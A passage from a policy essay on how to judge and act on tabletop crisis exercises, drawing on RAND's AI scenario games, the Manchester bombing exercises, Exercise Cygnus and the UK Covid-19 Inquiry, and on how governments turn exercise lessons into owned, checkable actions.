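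Writing up the exercise also requires judgement. In Robot Insurgency, for example, RAND's analysts decided which issues in the notes had mattered most. An analyst who expects attribution to be important will easily find it in the notes, but may leave out an awkward remark about pensions. A sponsor can check for this with little effort by asking two people who did not attend to read the notes and each list the main issues. If their lists differ a great deal, the report's list depends heavily on who wrote it.

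Readers also need to know about the sessions that nobody wrote up. If officials have a one-in-ten chance of failing badly in any session, an organiser who runs 20 sessions has an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad failure. A report on that session alone would be accurate but misleading. Scientists guard against this by registering studies in advance, as Guntermann and Lenz did with their analysis. A think tank could do the same by posting the scenario's title, the planned number of sessions and the main questions on its website, withholding until afterwards any details that would spoil the exercise.

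Organisers and funders may have a position on the subject. Smith and colleagues list eight donors, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, and state that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Several of these donors are known for funding work on the dangers of advanced AI. There is no reason to doubt RAND's statement, but funding can influence which scenarios are studied without changing any result. If donors pay for exercises on runaway AI, governments will read reports on that subject, and nobody will learn what the same officials would have said after a two-hour exercise on ordinary ransomware.

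Organisations that run games also tend to recommend them. After the Red Kraken game, CSIS proposed that Congress fund more games with AI agents. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* urges governments, funders and think tanks to invest in experimental wargames on AI. People who build a method usually believe in it, and they may well be right, since they know best what it can do. But a government should still ask someone who does not sell games whether interviews, technical tests or a review of past incidents would answer its question for less money.

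### Which claims a session can support

Schelling also gave a reason for playing games that does not depend on sample size. He argued that no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. Other people, under pressure to act in an unfamiliar situation, may discover possibilities that a planning team missed.

A single surprising idea from one player in one session can be a useful discovery, provided that somebody can check it, but it doesn't show how often officials think of it. In a single run of Robot Insurgency, for example, players pointed out that the attackers had probably compromised the telephone network. A government could follow this up without statistical evidence by asking its engineers whether the emergency lines use the same exchanges as everyone else's.

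Ideas that nobody can check deserve less weight, even when they are striking. A player who suggests that a runaway AI would negotiate has only raised a possibility, and it would be no more likely to be true if a hundred players agreed. An uneventful session isn't reassuring either, because the organisers cannot list what their players would never think of.

| Claim | Support from one session | How to check it |
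|---|---|---|
| This problem exists | A good lead | Look at the law, the contract or the network |
| This plan lacks an owner | A good lead | Ask each department who is responsible |
| Informed people disagree about this choice | Strong, if the notes record the disagreement | Compare players' written answers |
| Most officials would raise this problem | Very weak | Run many sessions with officials chosen at random |
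| This information changes decisions | Almost none | Run an experiment that varies the information |
| Officials would do this in a real crisis | Weak, even from experiments | Compare with records of real crises |
| This attack is likely | None, because the organisers wrote it | Use intelligence and technical tests |

An after-action report can move from the top of this table to the bottom in one sentence. "Players did not know who could order a shutdown" describes what happened in the exercise. "The government cannot order a shutdown" may be true, but someone has to check it. "The government would fail to stop an AI-enabled attack" is a forecast, which a tabletop exercise cannot test.

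Better reporting would help readers see the difference. The Robot Insurgency report already provides much of what they need, including a table of participants by type, the method of invitation, the donors and a note that the scenario changed slightly between runs. Organisers could also publish the full briefing, to show which ideas came from it, and give a denominator for every count. In Robot Insurgency, concerns about installing off switches in advance came up in the two runs that discussed prevention, and "two of the two runs that discussed it" means something different from "two of four runs".

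Policy exercises could follow researchers in sharing their underlying material. Schneider and colleagues posted their replication files, and *Human vs. Machine* has public data and code, except for information that would identify players. Policy exercises have more to protect, but a ministry could publish the anonymous decision forms without the transcript. It could also state before the first session what result would change its mind. If officials intend to ask for a new emergency power whether or not the players want one, the exercise is not evidence that the power is needed, and the report should not cite it as such.

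## Whether participants and institutions learn from exercises

An exercise can be worthwhile if it helps the players or their organisations handle the next real attack better, even if it proves nothing about the need for a new power. Researchers who evaluate training often use the Kirkpatrick model, which separates four outcomes: participants' reactions, what they learned, whether they behave differently afterwards, and whether their organisation gets better results. The table applies the model to the invented hospital exercise, in which the government had no agreement with the AI developer that offered to suspend the attackers' accounts.

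| Outcome | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | The digital affairs minister found the session useful | A form at the end |
| Learning | She knows that the government has no agreement with the developer | Questions before the session, after it and some months later |
| Behaviour | She has her staff negotiate an agreement | Ask to see the signed agreement |
| Results | In a real attack, the developer suspends the accounts within an hour | Compare the response with earlier ones |

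Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. The minister may remember the gap but never find time to close it, or she may sign an agreement that fails because nobody at the developer answers the phone at night. Evaluators mostly measure the first two outcomes, which they can do before the players leave.

### What evaluations measure

In 2024, Vykopal and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on cyber security tabletops. Only three dealt with assessing the participants, and only one of those offered a structured method. Six evaluated the exercise itself, mostly through trainees' comments, surveys or a closing discussion, and none reported using a specific research method.

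The same group, at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, has since published a much larger study, *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2026). It draws 24 lessons from 25 exercises with 743 participants, most of them undergraduates. Participants used a web platform that sends out injects, imitates tools such as email and a firewall, and logs what each team does. The researchers, who also developed the platform, saw more engagement and collaboration, but they relied on questionnaires and discussions among eight instructors, with no comparison group and no follow-up months later. The study is a good guide to running such exercises, but it provides only weak evidence on whether students would handle a real incident better.

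The most useful lesson for policy exercises is Vykopal and colleagues' view that most of the learning happens in the debrief, when trainees compare their decisions and hear why the designers built the scenario as they did. Trainees consistently wanted more time for this than the schedule allowed. They may also leave without a checklist or a commitment to a next step. The software can create what the researchers call an "illusion of coverage", in which a facilitator works through every inject but misses that one group has been stuck for half an hour. A facilitator running an exercise for ministers from a printed script can make the same mistake.

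Research on health emergency exercises is more extensive but has a similar gap. A 2017 scoping review led by Elena Skryabina covered 86 studies. After exercises, participants knew more about emergency procedures and felt more competent and confident, and organisations most often reported finding gaps in their plans. Only a few studies followed the effects into daily work or a real emergency, so it is unclear whether the gains lasted. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, ten of which evaluated a single exercise. Only six of the 15 reported enough to meet more than half of the review's quality criteria. One of the better-designed studies, of a smallpox tabletop, surveyed participants again one and six months later.

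Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. The United States spent well over $20 billion on health security in the dozen years after 2002, yet had little systematic data for comparing its programmes, according to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (2014). Large emergencies are rare, so researchers can seldom see whether the preparation worked.

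Participants' opinions are much easier to collect than evidence of learning. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that more than 85 per cent of participants in Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that the exercise had left them better prepared. They may have been right, but a session that exposed serious failures could teach people more while leaving them feeling less prepared, and a flattering one could do the opposite. Organisers should therefore not treat a high score as proof of learning.

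### Two exercises before the Manchester bombing

In March 2017 health services in Manchester held two exercises a week apart. Exercise Elsa was a tabletop in which 108 people, mainly commanders, used a new plan for distributing about 400 casualties among the region's hospitals. In Exercise Socrates, staff responded in real time to a simulated bombing and shooting at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed medical treatment.

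Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in a recent exercise rated their own training higher on average than the 50 who had not (3.61 against 3.06). The two groups did not differ significantly on the other 17 main measures, which included their own performance and their organisation's coordination.

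The researchers overstate their study when they call it "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response, because people rated themselves and most of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which helped to test the casualty plan in the exercises. The survey also does not show that the exercises failed. With groups of 36 and 50, it could reliably detect only fairly large differences. If the exercises improved a plan that every hospital then used, staff who had missed them would have benefited too, and a comparison between the two groups would not show that benefit.

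Interviews with 21 of the Manchester responders are more persuasive because they describe specific decisions. One responder had learned from the exercise to keep operating theatres free for head injuries, and chose patients for surgery differently that night. Another described keeping injured parents and children together, which nobody had considered before the exercise. Staff had also fixed small problems in the blood supply that the exercise had exposed. The casualty plan was still in development when the bomb went off, and one responder said they would not have used it without the confidence that Socrates gave them. The responders were recalling events from several months earlier, but they described changes in behaviour that a satisfaction form would not record.

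When asked directly, 24 of the 28 people who had attended Socrates said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa. The numbers are small, eight people had attended both, and a commander may get something different from an exercise than a surgeon does. Still, organisers of a tabletop should hesitate before claiming that it prepares people to carry out a plan. An operational exercise need not be expensive. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) found in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers* that cheaper simulations like the kind used in Socrates offer many of the same learning benefits as full-scale drills.

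The attack came only about two months after the exercise. One responder panicked for a few minutes, found the card listing the actions for their role and then "fell into training mode", but could not say whether the same would have happened if the attack had come six months after the exercise.

### Exercise Cygnus and the pandemic

The Manchester example shows what people can still remember after two months. The British government had more than three years after Exercise Cygnus to act on what it had learned.

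Public Health England ran Cygnus for the Department of Health in October 2016. More than 950 people took part over three days, mostly from their usual workplaces. They communicated by email and telephone and reported to four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

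The exercise report, which the government later released as Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic" and listed 22 lessons. Local responders doubted that care homes and other social services could look after the patients hospitals planned to move out. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and they were losing that knowledge as people left.

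The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, traces what happened next.

| Date | Follow-up to Cygnus |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | A committee of ministers discusses pandemic flu without mentioning the exercise's main conclusion, and never meets again |
| March 2017 | Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which is due to finish its work by early 2018 |
| August 2017 | A senior official warns that the programme still lacks resources |
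| November 2018 to November 2019 | The board does not meet |
| June 2020 | 14 of the 22 lessons remain incomplete, three months into the first lockdown |

The board produced a draft emergency bill and some plans for managing large numbers of deaths. Much of the rest stopped when the government moved staff to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. Two former ministers told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had helped, because it brought in about 15,000 extra staff the government could redeploy to the pandemic. The Inquiry accepted the benefits but found that the work on Cygnus would have missed its deadline anyway. It also objected to a system that had to stop preparing for one emergency to prepare for another.

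A smaller exercise earlier in 2016 was closer to the COVID-19 pandemic. Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, and produced 12 actions. They included a briefing on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health never assigned the actions to anyone, and staff completed neither the briefing nor the comparison.

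The Inquiry concluded that the country would have been far better prepared if the government had acted on its past exercises. That is convincing for hospital and care home capacity. But acting on all 22 lessons from Cygnus would not have created a system of mass testing and contact tracing, because the scenario started too late for players to try to stop the virus from spreading. Alice dealt with containment, but for an outbreak of only 50 confirmed cases. Nobody combined the two exercises to ask how Britain might contain a new disease on the scale of a pandemic.

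The US health department finished Crimson Contagion, an exercise on pandemic influenza, in August 2019. The first known American case of COVID-19 followed about five months later, so Crimson Contagion is a much weaker test than Cygnus of whether a government acts on what it learns.

### What carries over to cyber attacks

The failures after Cygnus were administrative and could easily follow a cyber exercise. Departments left actions unassigned, moved staff to the next emergency and kept the findings from people who needed them. Only eight of 42 local emergency partnerships took part in the exercise, and the association that represents local councils did not see the report until another organisation's legal action led to its release in 2020. In cyber security, the people left out might be the hospital IT staff who would have to disconnect the machines.

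Secrecy is better justified for cyber exercises than for pandemic exercises, however, because attackers can read the reports. A government may reasonably withhold the name of an unprotected system until it is protected, provided that the people who run the system know it is unprotected.

Some lessons also stay true longer than others. Most of what Cygnus found in 2016 was still true in 2020, and a finding that nobody has the authority to disconnect a network will probably hold until somebody fixes the problem. A finding about what AI agents can do may be out of date within months. Sponsors can therefore put institutional lessons first and treat technical ones as questions to test again.

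Cyber agencies have more chances than health services to see how people act after an exercise, because companies and ministries deal with intrusions all the time, while pandemics and mass-casualty attacks are rare. An agency that sets up a night-time contact after an exercise can check its records of ordinary incidents to see how quickly the contact responds. Small incidents won't show how the government would cope with a national crisis, but they give evidence about behaviour that a health ministry might wait decades to get.

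Eligible Receiver 97 is the closest cyber parallel to the Manchester exercises. About eight months after it, real intruders broke into Pentagon computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were teenagers. The exercise had prepared officials to take an intrusion seriously but had not given them a reliable way to tell who was behind one. Both events contributed to the creation of the joint cyber command, so nobody can say whether the exercise alone would have led to it.

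### Turning a lesson into a change

The wording of the Cygnus report made it easy not to act. The report suggested that organisations review the lessons "to assess if any further action is appropriate", and many of its proposals were that "consideration should be given" to a measure. A department can satisfy such a recommendation by discussing the measure, even if it then does nothing. The table shows how the organisers of the hospital exercise could avoid this.

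| Element | Easy to ignore | Possible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Improve relations with AI developers | Sign agreements with two developers on suspending attackers' accounts |
| Owner | Relevant departments | The deputy head of the cyber agency |
| Deadline | As soon as practicable | 31 May 2027 |
| Money | Existing budgets | €200,000 for legal work and a contact on call at night |
| Repeat | A future exercise | An unannounced call to each developer at two in the morning in June |
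| Independent check | The agency reports its own progress | The national auditor listens to the call and tells parliament the result |

A named owner matters most at the start, as the fate of the Alice actions suggests, but an owner without staff can do little. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had two chairs, a work plan and a deadline, but it depended on a department under pressure from other work. When ministers approve an action, they could therefore state which other work will stop if the same people are needed for a crisis. Otherwise, the preparation will probably stop first.

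The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends that governments publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six months, naming who will take each step. The Cygnus report is dated almost nine months after the exercise. The Inquiry allows an exception for national security, which officials could apply to nearly every exercise on AI-enabled attacks. They could still publish the number of actions, how many are overdue and which department is responsible for each. CISA took about seven months to get from its first AI exercise to a public playbook, so these deadlines are demanding but not unreasonable.

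Chambers and colleagues describe a "hot" debrief straight after the exercise and a "cold" one a few weeks later, when people have had time to reflect. Organisers can use the cold debrief to encourage the owners of follow-up actions to start work, because they have a reason to do so if they know they will have to report to the same players.

In a FedScoop commentary, *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu argues that teams should repeat the relevant part of an exercise to see whether a change worked, because closing a repair ticket shows only that somebody completed a task. In her example, an attacker uses stolen credentials to approach an essential system. The security team spots this, but the analyst does not know who can approve disabling the account, and the warning sent to a federal partner lacks the technical details needed to act on it.

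Hsu wants agencies and companies to agree beforehand on what would count as success, because one team may be satisfied with an alert while another expects the attack to be contained. She suggests recording how long each decision took, whether containment stopped the attacker, how it affected the service and whether partners could use the evidence they received. This advice is sound, and most of it requires little more than timing events and taking notes. She also recommends "adversarial exposure validation", in which teams test whether their defences interrupt an attacker's methods. Security companies sell products for this, so before buying one, an agency should decide whether its problem is weak defences or people not responding when contacted.

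Pass criteria can conflict with the no-fault environment that policy exercises need. Organisers can reduce the conflict by applying the criteria only to procedures, such as getting an account suspended within an hour, and discussing ministers' judgement in the debrief. They should also change the scenario between tests, because players who always face the same stolen password may learn the exercise without getting better at responding.

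The Inquiry recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. Technical assumptions about AI-enabled attacks need updating more often than that, although the interval may suit a large exercise involving ministers if smaller tests take place in between. The Inquiry also recommends a report to parliament on preparedness every three years and an outside "red team", meaning independent experts who challenge the plans for an exercise. The UK government says it has made significant changes to its crisis structures in response, and it published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025. In 2026 it put its assessment of 23 national response capabilities through a red-team review for the first time, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). It is not yet clear whether these changes will last when another emergency competes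 for the same staff.

### When exercises do harm

Matt Hancock, who became Britain's health secretary in 2018, told the Inquiry that hearing about Cygnus and its follow-up board had reassured him, because it seemed that "essentially everything was in hand". Within months of his appointment, the board stopped meeting for a year. An exercise can create false confidence even when its findings are alarming, because ministers may mistake the existence of a follow-up programme for progress.

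Players can become overconfident too. If most predict they could reach the AI developer within 20 minutes on a Sunday, and a test call takes four hours, they will learn more from the difference than from another hour of discussion.

A government can also practise for the wrong crisis. Mengesha and colleagues argue that capabilities built for one scenario rarely work well in others. Britain had ranked pandemic influenza as its greatest risk for more than a decade, and had not planned for a virus that people without symptoms could spread. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by FEMA involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities drawn from them.

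Their alternative is to write a varied set of scenarios and ask which government capabilities would help in each. They take four kinds of AI threat and vary three features of each, such as whether the harm is intended, which gives eight combinations per threat. In a pilot, coordination among institutions and joint international action ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. When they counted only measures that would stop the crisis, containing the deployed AI system ranked first. The team had rated 13 of 65 capabilities, with no more than two raters for each, so the ranking is only an illustration. But organisers can easily borrow the method by checking a proposed lesson against several scenarios before anyone spends money on it.

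The Manchester exercises are a reason not to take this too far. Staff there benefited because they had practised for something very similar, including a similar number of casualties. A scenario vague enough to represent any emergency might have taught them less. A government can get some of the benefits of both approaches by practising specific tasks, such as disconnecting a hospital or warning an ally, in scenarios that differ from one session to the next.

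Another drawback of dramatic scenarios is that people remember them. A minister who has spent two hours fighting runaway AI agents in an exercise may suspect them too readily when a criminal uses a stolen password, and may fund defences against the rarer danger. The Inquiry acknowledges that exercises can distract ministers from more urgent work. One article in the review by Chambers and colleagues, based on more than 30 exercises, recommends building new exercises around problems that earlier ones exposed, rather than around scenarios. If a session on runaway AI reveals that nobody can authorise a shutdown, the next one could be about ordinary ransomware at a hospital, with the same official having to find out by noon who is allowed to switch off the network.
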